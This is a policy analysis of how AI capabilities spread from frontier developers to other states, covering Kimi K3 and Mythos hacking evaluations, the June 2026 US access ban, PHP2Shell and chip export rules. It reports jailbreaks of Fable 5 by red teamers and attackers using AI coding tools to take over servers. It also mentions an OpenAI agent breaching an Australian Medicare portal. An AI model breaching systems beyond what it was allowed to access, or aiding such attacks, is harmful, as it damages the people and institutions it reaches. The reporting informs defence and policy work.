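Some observers thought Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, had nearly closed the gap with the leading American models. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, thinks the model overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 above GPT-5.5, which had come out less than three months earlier, and behind only the newest American models.

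Hacking tests gave a different result. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) had K3 attempt a simulated attack on a corporate network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. In another test, which used 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best American models took full control of the target with 20 of the flaws on average, while K3 could not do so with any.

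K3 did finish the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so a model whose parameters Moonshot had promised to publish within days could already break into a small, badly defended network. But it had not matched the jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in April in GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index lay exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. K3 was therefore probably a strong model in line with the existing trend, though the gap may have shrunk in ordinary coding and office work, which Artificial Analysis weighs more heavily than hacking.

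### Why followers catch up while leaders stay ahead

Followers can keep arriving a few months late for years on end. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple model. Suppose a developer spends *i* dollars on computing power for training. Hardware turns the dollars into a number of operations, f_h(i), and algorithms turn the operations into performance:

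p = f_a(f_h(i))

Over time, chips provide more computation per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

As a result, reaching a fixed level of performance takes less money each year, so more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A fixed budget also buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect. The improvements that let others reach the old frontier also let the biggest spenders move further beyond it. Unless performance hits a ceiling, the biggest spenders keep discovering new capabilities first, and everyone else gets them later. These include dangerous capabilities, such as finding exploitable software flaws or evading human control.

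The model also gives a rough prediction of the lag. Pilz and colleagues report that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and that algorithmic progress halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together these halve the cost of a given result about every six and a half months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget has to wait 3.3 halvings, or nearly 22 months, to match the leader's result.

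The observed lag is much shorter. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, put together. Yet GLM-5.2 was about six months behind. For a tenfold handicap to cost only six months, the price of a given result would have to halve every 1.8 months. Language models probably do improve faster than image classifiers did, and a company's total spending is a poor measure of what it spends on training one model. Estimates for single models point the same way, though. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computation to train as Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored within two points of it. (Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.)

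The size of the gap depends partly on how much followers learn from the leaders' work. The simple model assumes that every developer has equal access to improvements in efficiency. In practice, leaders keep some of their methods secret, which widens the gap. But when a developer publishes a model's parameters, others can use the model without paying to train it. Followers can also train their own models on a leading model's output, a practice called distillation.

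Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest spenders can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", and they want governments to use that time to prepare for the capabilities behind those risks to spread. This supports work in frontier states but doesn't make work elsewhere pointless.

### The argument for concentrating on frontier states

Short timelines turn this mechanism into a stronger argument:

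1. Transformative AI will arrive soon.
2. What the first developers do with it will settle the outcome.
3. Work in follower and recipient states takes years to produce results.
4. Therefore its results will come too late, and effort should go to the states where the first developers are.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that work in frontier states can succeed in the time available. Passing a US federal law can take as long as setting up a new regulator in Brazil. Talking to a company's safety team can be much quicker, so the argument supports working directly with developers more strongly than it supports American policy work in general.

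Google DeepMind estimates that transformative AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and Astralis that it will probably arrive within a decade. Both estimates leave time for a two-year project. A regulator that takes 24 months to build would be ready in January 2029 if work began in January 2027, a year or two before the end of DeepMind's period. Progress has sped up, which favours the shorter estimates. Epoch AI measured index gains of 6 points a year for models that do not reason step by step, and more than twice that rate since September 2024. But we cannot tell from faster gains what score would make AI transformative.

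It is easy to believe that the first developers settle the outcome for misalignment. If a company loses control of its system and nobody can shut it down, a regulator elsewhere can do little. The same is true if a faction seizes power with the first sufficiently capable system. For misuse, the outcome depends on many later events, including what a gang can do once an open-weight model is equally capable.

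The importance of a lead of a few months also depends on whether it grows. Suppose that followers are 7 points behind, which is six months at the present pace, and that AI research done by AI triples the leader's pace to 42 points a year while the followers stay at 14. A year later they are 35 points behind, and at their own pace they need two and a half years to reach the level the leader has by then. The decisions of a developer that far ahead might well determine much of the outcome. Although the frontier's pace more than doubled after September 2024, Chinese developers have so far continued to trail by roughly the same number of months. But they kept the gap from growing partly by copying methods that anyone could copy, and a leader whose own systems did most of its research would publish less.

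If the argument is right, it applies to China as well, since a Chinese developer that trails by about six months is also a follower. If everything is settled within weeks of the first system, work on Chinese companies comes too late for the same reason as work in Nairobi, and the whole budget should go to the United States. The usual reply is that Chinese competition affects how carefully American companies behave. That is a good reply, but it implies that a country can matter a great deal without being first.

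Elsewhere, building a university field from nothing clearly takes too long, but adding staff to an existing cybersecurity agency is much faster. The same programme can be useless on a short timeline and valuable on a longer one.

### A regulator that takes two years to build

In a hypothetical example, a recipient state starts today and needs 24 months to build a regulator with technical staff, legal powers and a plan for AI-assisted attacks. A leading developer builds a transformative system after either two or ten years, and an open-weight model of the same ability follows six months later.

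| | Two-year timeline | Ten-year timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator ready | month 24 | month 24 |
| Leading system appears | month 24 | month 120 |
| Open-weight equivalent appears | month 30 | month 126 |
| Time in operation before the leading system | none | 96 months |
| Time in operation before the open-weight equivalent | 6 months | 102 months |

On the two-year timeline, the regulator has only as much time as the lag provides, whether that is four months or eight. If the project runs 25% over schedule, as government programmes often do, a six-month lag is used up. On the ten-year timeline, the lag hardly matters, since it adds six months to the 96 the regulator already has.

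Someone unsure of the timeline should not simply take the average. Suppose they give the two-year timeline a probability of 70%. The regulator's expected time in operation before the open-weight model is then 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 102, or about 35 months, and 31 of those months come from the timeline they think less likely. If each month of operation is worth roughly the same, a funder can reasonably back the regulator while expecting short timelines. Two considerations weaken this case. The final months before a dangerous model spreads may be worth far more than quiet ones years earlier, and money spent on leading developers may do more good on a two-year timeline.

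If a government starts preparing only when the leading system appears, because voters and ministers do not take the danger seriously until then, its regulator will be ready 24 months later. By that time, the open-weight model will have been available for 18 months. This is true on both timelines, because a government that waits for proof does not use even ten years of notice to prepare.

### The lag as warning time

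AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Defenders can use a strong model to find and fix flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. Pilz and colleagues make the same point but add that it may not hold in areas such as biotechnology, where attackers may keep the advantage even against defenders with better models.

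A lag of four to seven months is enough time to patch known software flaws or rehearse an emergency plan, but not nearly enough to create an agency. The warning is therefore useful mainly to countries that already have people whose job is to respond, which strengthens the case for building capacity early, even in countries far from the frontier.

The lag gives other countries time to prepare only if someone warns them about what the leading models can do. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments set up ways for large developers to share what they find, but a country relying on those warnings has no power to demand them from an American company. Its regulator may first learn of a dangerous capability from a press release or an attack. Persuading developers and their governments to warn other countries early could therefore be worth more than lengthening the lag by months.

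Someone with access to a leading model can use it to attack a hospital in Jakarta on the day of its release, with only the developer's safeguards and the hospital's defences in the way. The lag therefore protects only against people who could not get past those safeguards or who want to avoid being watched. When the capability reaches open models, it tends to be cheap as well. AISI estimates that one attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro also made less progress.

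### What shortens or lengthens the lag

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, shortens the lag. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic competes with these companies, so its accusation alone would be weak evidence, but the practice extends well beyond them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. Neither source shows how many months distillation saves. Theft of a model's parameters would be worse, because it would eliminate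 the lag for the thief, and for everyone else if the thief published the parameters.

A developer that gives its best system only to selected users probably slows followers down, because they cannot train on the answers of a model they cannot query. Restricted release also keeps other governments from testing the model or seeing what is coming. And it makes the published lags too small, since Epoch AI can compare only models with enough public test results.

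American policy now aims to lengthen the lag. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes a new US Commerce Department rule and a simultaneous effort by American companies to block the methods that Chinese developers have relied on. China might also slow the spread of its own models. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) discusses a proposal from China's commerce ministry to require approval before companies share frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert think the reaction was overblown because open-source technology would get automatic approval, but the same rule could later become a real control.

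The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects to leave 12 or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas. A longer interval raises the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier on release day as the last one was, because the leaders keep advancing while the follower's newest model gets older. The average lag is the release-day lag plus half the interval, so going from six months to 12 would give a recipient state about three more months on average, or more if each new model also arrived further behind. Other Chinese companies would fill some of the gaps between Moonshot's releases, unless the same restrictions slowed them too.

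## Hacking-capable models and the 2026 ban on foreign access

In spring 2026 Anthropic considered one of its models too good at hacking to sell to the public. Over the next three months the company, and then the US government, decided who could use it and its successors. Most other countries had no part in either decision, though they run the same software and face the same criminals.

### Project Glasswing

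Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a model as good. The launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) were eleven American organisations, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that look after open-source software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an outsider crash any machine running OpenBSD.

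Few foreign organisations had access to the model at first. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that in early June the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the model and had published tests of it. Anthropic had reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, and had offered access to the EU. Most other governments and central banks had no access. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the company then invited about 150 more organisations to use it.

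Exclusion probably harmed these countries less than it seemed to. When a partner repairs a flaw in Linux, the repair works in every country that installs it. The harm was greater for software that only one country uses, such as a national tax system, because no partner had a reason to look at it.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of a slightly stronger model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which refuses many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went mainly to vetted organisations. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to sort hundreds of millions of users by nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer.

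| From | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview: eleven partners, over 40 other organisations, US agencies and AISI |
| Early June | Mythos Preview: about 150 more organisations invited |
| 9 June | Fable 5: anyone. Mythos 5: mainly vetted organisations |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5: no customers |
| Late June | Mythos 5: over 100 American companies and federal agencies |
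| 1 July | Fable 5: anyone. Mythos 5: vetted organisations |

Until then, American export controls had mainly covered chips and other hardware (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). The order extended them to the use of a finished model over the internet. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they now need ways to check their users' nationality.

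The department lifted the ban on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) gives the conditions from a letter by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work out protocols with the government for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the ban. Anthropic also promised to let federal agencies test its frontier models before release, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

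The government made a request to OpenAI rather than issuing an order. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners and delayed the public launch, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite optimal. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order letting developers volunteer their models for up to 30 days of government testing before release. Within weeks, officials had used a voluntary scheme, an informal request and a ban, none of them based on an AI statute.

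### Official reasons and other explanations

The government cited national security. Officials feared that hostile users would "jailbreak" Fable 5, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic believed they were worried about a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

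But other people had found more serious weaknesses. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, which attacks models to test them. His team got malicious answers to single questions within hours. After two more days, it could sometimes make the model carry out several steps of an attack. The Wall Street Journal reported that another trigger was a call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, to the treasury secretary. Jassy said his researchers had obtained information from Fable 5 that could help with cyberattacks. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said the White House had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model and the company had declined.

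Anthropic argued in its defence that nobody can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks. It aimed to keep each jailbreak narrow or expensive and to catch misuse through monitoring, for which it stored customers' data for 30 days. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks most of the model's hacking abilities. This is compatible with Davies's account, since he claimed only substantial progress towards one.

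Critics suspected other motives, and Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, mentions two in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Anthropic had reportedly given a South Korean telecoms company a powerful version of the model without the White House's permission. Anthropic was also in a long dispute with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it for refusing to let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Froman thinks the exact cause matters less than the lack of a law, which forces officials to improvise with export controls. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

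The order was poorly suited to the danger officials described. It would have let an American criminal keep trying to jailbreak Fable 5 while barring a British hospital's security team from using it. A ban on foreigners makes more sense against Chinese or Russian intelligence agencies, which the administration also named as a concern.

### Reactions in Europe and Britain

Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, agreed that the new models raised serious security concerns but said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. The French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau called the ban a wake-up call and urged Europeans to back companies such as Mistral AI in Paris. Even after the ban ended, some European lawmakers described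 Washington's power over the models as a kill switch.

These complaints were as much about losing a useful product as about safety, and several of the people who made them already wanted a European AI industry. Still, the ban exposed a weakness in relying on controls in the United States. The people who operate those controls answer to American voters, and they may cut off defenders abroad just when those defenders need access. Froman expects other countries to choose between American models they could lose at any time and open models, largely Chinese, that are less capable and carry their own risks.

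### How large the threat was

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat Mythos as a national security risk that needed urgent action. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. The most careful attempt to settle the matter is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates two skills an attacker needs, discovering a flaw in software and then developing an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it.

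To measure the second skill, Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. According to Epoch, some people had found the two models roughly equal partly because they tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and partly because some benchmarks were so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

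The evidence on discovering flaws is more ambiguous. At 21 organisations that Epoch tracked, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Epoch thinks the model's advantage in discovery is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

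The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model was a step up over earlier ones and significantly better at simulated multi-step attacks. The technology reporter Tom Quinn noted that the institute could not say whether it could break into well-defended systems. So the best-supported fear in mid-2026 was faster attacks on weakly defended targets. Software companies normally publish a fix and leave customers to install it, and an attacker can study the fix to learn what was wrong. If AI can turn that knowledge into an exploit within hours, the places that are slowest to install fixes lose most.

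### Where each kind of risk can be stopped

Only the few companies that train and run the leading systems can do much about misalignment at its source, but others can suffer the damage. After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, Australia could improve the portal's security, but only OpenAI could change the agent. A recipient state can and probably should keep AI agents away from its power grid controls, but that would not help much against a system that had escaped its developer's control altogether.

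Misuse can start in any country where someone has a capable model and can harm any country with a weak target. For cyberattacks, most of the protective work has to happen where the target is. If the target is a hospital in Jakarta, for example, people there have to install updates, detect the intruder and restore records from a backup. Chatham House cites the computer worm that disrupted hospitals across England in 2017 and reached more than 200,000 machines worldwide before a researcher found a way to stop it. The worm hit English hospitals because their systems were vulnerable, not because anyone had targeted them.

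Biological weapons are different because epidemics cross borders. A country that screens orders for synthetic DNA protects its neighbours as well as itself, but an attacker can still order from a country that doesn't screen. Someone worried about engineered pandemics should therefore look for countries with DNA suppliers but no screening, whether or not those countries are likely victims.

### Adaptation buffers

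Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, takes this reasoning further in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, which criticises plans to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely. She distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is the most advanced system of the day, and governments can watch the few organisations that own the enormous computing clusters needed to build it. A fixed-capability target is one particular ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid. Any given ability gets cheaper to reproduce over time, so a government that wanted to keep it rare would have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. Toner compares this to a world where nuclear weapons need less uranium every year, until inspectors have to suspect anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains a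 little uranium.

Misuse becomes possible once attackers' models reach a fixed level of capability, so Toner wants societies to treat the follower lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. Her examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning for recovery from a large cyberattack, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. Developers can lengthen the buffer by temporarily delaying the release of open versions, and testers can help societies use it better by improving their forecasts of which dangerous abilities are coming.

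She concedes that the approach may fail if progress is so fast that several threats arrive together, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also excludes loss of control from the argument, because people have long experience of adapting to new tools in bad hands but none with machines more capable than themselves. She still sees promise in chip export controls for frontier targets. Her position is therefore compatible with spending heavily in Washington, though it is a reason against spending there to stop misuse permanently.

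*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and co-authors, offers a framework for using the time. Some measures act on the model or on who can get it, while adaptation covers the later steps, from the use of a model to the harm that follows. A shorter account, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, applies this to spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent emails tailored to each victim. A country can discourage criminals from using AI in this way (avoidance), stop the emails from succeeding (defence) or repair the damage (remedy). Respective examples would be prosecutions, a bank's checks on unusual payments and compensation for victims. The bank and the compensation scheme have to be where the victims are, and no rule for developers in California can replace them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*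 criticises nonproliferation for relying on one choke point, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

Epoch's estimate and AISI's measurements together imply a buffer of roughly 11 to 14 months before open models match Mythos Preview. Epoch's estimate is that leading models on the old trend would have reached the same level about seven months after April, in November 2026. If open models trail that trend by the four to seven months that AISI measured, they will reach it between March and June 2027. Epoch's confidence interval widens this range to November 2026 through the end of 2027.

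### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, a flaw that AI helped to uncover tested this idea in practice. PHP, a free programming language, runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that maintains it, released emergency fixes for two flaws that let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in. Security researchers call the flaws PHP2Shell.

*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an audit found one of the flaws in 2024. Work on it stalled because the maintainers knew of no way to use it to take over a server, and every fix they considered might have broken other software. Then in 2026 the security firm Calif built working exploits with the help of AI. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a key role. For this flaw, AI thus helped mainly with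 building the exploit, which is also the skill in which Epoch found the clearest jump.

The foundation told the biggest web hosts first so they could protect their customers before the public announcement. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that the secret largely held. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempted attacks came on 17 October, four days before the patches. The foundation had to publish earlier than planned. According to ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026), governments and companies worked through the night to update their software, and some took websites offline.

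The worst attack described in detail came on 25 October. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the Israeli security firm Dream attributes it to a group with suspected links to China. The group took full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, including three in a network affiliated with the US government. It had searched worldwide for exposed machines, then kept only those in these four countries. Dream found Anthropic's Claude Code among the attackers' tools, along with a hacking program that used models from DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi series.

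Three of the four countries are middle powers, which fits Leicht's prediction that AI misuse will hit such countries early. He expects this because they are rich enough to be worth robbing, but the choice of targets looks more like espionage than theft, so it only weakly supports his reasoning. The targets also give no sign that poorer countries were in special danger from this group.

*5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported that by 27 October researchers had still not seen the mass attacks many people had feared. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted. It is hard to tell, because either a weak threat or a quick response would result in few attacks. Whittaker credits both the early warning given to large hosts and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws, which he calls luck.

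Large hosts had weeks to prepare, but small organisations running their own old servers learned of the flaws when the attackers did. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*, reports that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, set federal agencies a deadline of 29 October, three days after it confirmed the attacks. A similar rule elsewhere would cost little, but it would require an agency with the authority to set a deadline and enough staff to check that others meet it.

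### Safeguards and release decisions

One objection to focusing on recipient states is that developers' safeguards and release decisions also limit misuse, in every country at once. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview gave defenders time everywhere, including in places that had no access to it. Persuading one company to do this could achieve more than a cybersecurity programme in any single country. The people who tested Fable 5's safeguards were also working to limit misuse at the source, and some of the most effective of them were based in London.

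The objection is strong while a dangerous ability exists only in models that a few developers control. Once an open-weight model has it, safeguards on other companies' models don't stop anyone willing to switch. So for each ability, the share of misuse risk that work in frontier states can address falls over time, while new abilities keep appearing there first. Someone who expects progress to continue has reason to keep funding work both in frontier states and elsewhere.

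In the October attack, for example, the attackers had tools from an American company that polices its users and models from Chinese companies that publish their parameters. Dream's evidence does not show how much each contributed, or whether Claude refused any of the work. But it suggests that strict safeguards at one company are not enough when attackers can combine several models.

A second objection concerns neglectedness. Anthropic roughly estimates that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, enough to give banks, ministries and insurers strong reasons to pay for their own defence. A safety funder who adds a million dollars to cybersecurity in Japan or Germany will probably change little, but the same money would go further in a country with no working incident-response team.

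It might go further still in maintaining the shared software that all countries rely on. Whittaker reports that the PHP Foundation receives more and more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same, and that large companies that depend on PHP do not pay their share. Money for its maintainers would protect servers in both Nairobi and New York, so it does not fit into a budget divided by country.

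## The 2025 US rule on exporting AI chips

Almost all the chips that train advanced AI come from a few companies. American firms, above all Nvidia, design them, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of them. Since October 2022 the US government has used this concentration to keep the best chips from China. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration also tried to limit how much AI computing power most of the world could buy.

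The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. Exporters already needed a licence from BIS to send advanced chips to China and some other countries. The diffusion rule extended that requirement to the whole world, then relaxed it by different amounts for different destinations.

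### Tiers, caps and authorised operators

Companies based in eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany, the UK and Taiwan, could buy the most advanced chips without a licence once they had certified that they would follow certain conditions. BIS kept its near-total ban on sales to China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes. The remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, faced a cap.

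BIS measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which combines how many calculations a chip does per second with how precise they are. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training models in 2024, has a TPP of about 15,800. The limits for a capped country were as follows.

| Buyer | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Any one buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
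| All buyers under ordinary licences, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One authorised operator, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One authorised operator, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

By 2027, a single authorised data-centre operator could own more than six times as much AI computing power as ordinary licences allowed for its whole country. BIS intended this, writing that the caps would encourage companies to seek authorisation, which they could get only by accepting its security conditions.

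A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for a universal authorisation, which let it build data centres anywhere except in embargoed countries. It had to keep at least 75% of its computing power in those 19 countries and no more than 7% in any other country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A company based elsewhere could apply for a national authorisation, subject to the limits in the table's last two rows.

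BIS placed conditions on recipients too. Applicants for national authorisation had to disclose business ties to the governments and armed forces of embargoed countries, commit to security measures that officials could verify, and pass a review by several departments. Even buyers in the allied countries had to certify that they would not re-export the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent such companies enough computing power to train a frontier model. A capped country could get its cap raised by up to 100% if its government gave the US government assurances that it would protect the chips.

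BIS also put export controls on model weights (trained parameters) for the first time. The controls covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and BIS would normally refuse licences to send their weights outside the allied countries. This included models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model less capable than the best open one, because anyone who wanted to do harm could download the open one. This means BIS expected to control a capability only until open models caught up. The rule still let foreigners use American models over the internet, the kind of access that the Commerce Department cut off for Anthropic's models in June 2026.

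### What BIS wanted from the rule

BIS justified the rule mostly by the risk of misuse, citing intelligence assessments that AI could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and strengthen foreign armed forces. It also wanted to keep the largest clusters of chips in places where theft and diversion were unlikely, and to help American companies keep their lead.

BIS also expected the rule to give officials time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and develop safeguards, before the best weights and biggest clusters spread. BIS set the limits for national operators about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need. This would have built a follower lag into the regulations, but only for hardware, because a company in a capped country could still have downloaded a Chinese model that trailed the frontier by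 six months.

The BIS rule set no requirements for how American developers train or test their systems. It would therefore have helped with misalignment only indirectly, by keeping the largest clusters in countries whose governments might later regulate how companies used them.

### Withdrawal

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS would not enforce it. The official reasons, according to Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*, were that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations.

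The diplomatic complaint had some merit, because only ten of the EU's 27 members were on the list of allies. The other 17, including Poland and Portugal, would have faced caps even though they share a single market with France and Germany. The administration could have fixed this by lengthening the list, but it instead dropped the whole system of caps, which Nvidia and other companies had also opposed.

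For the next 18 months the diffusion rule remained formally in place but unenforced while officials worked on a replacement. Some older controls remained in force, and BIS confirmed in 2026 that exporters still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, as lawyers explain in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

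### Deals in place of a formula

According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, the withdrawal opened up AI collaboration with countries that the caps would have constrained. The Gulf states benefited first. In the same week, President Trump toured the region and agreed with the United Arab Emirates on a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to each of two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. A GB300 has well over twice the computing power of an H100, so either approval alone would have exceeded a whole country's ordinary cap for three years. Under the diffusion rule, G42 and Humain might have qualified as authorised operators on terms that BIS had published for everyone, but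 after the withdrawal each government had to negotiate its own terms.

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of American companies offer foreign buyers whole packages of chips, cloud services and models, with support from federal lenders. His officials saw large exports as a way to win customers before Chinese suppliers did, whereas Biden's had considered them dangerous and wanted to ration them.

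Policy towards China loosened as well. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the revenue. A Federal Register notice the next month replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips below a certain performance level. Applicants must certify, among other things, that the sales will not delay orders from American customers. The looser policy had modest results. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell to 9% in the 2026 financial year, and that by May the company assumed no data-centre sales there in its forecast.

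### The rule now in force

Policy tightened again in November 2026. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia opened an investigation into its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after he admitted to an affair with an executive of Megaspeed, a large customer, whom the US government suspects of spying for China. Megaspeed, which is nominally Singaporean, had bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and US officials were investigating whether it had smuggled chips into China.

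A week later, BIS (2026) released a new rule and stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. It took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main changes:

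- BIS formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. It kept its claim to jurisdiction over advanced chips made with American technology anywhere in the world.
- Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American-owned company. BIS cited the risk of diversion. It also restored the licence requirements that had covered various other countries before 2025.
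- Exporters need a licence for any country if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s, a little over a third of what DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model in 2024.

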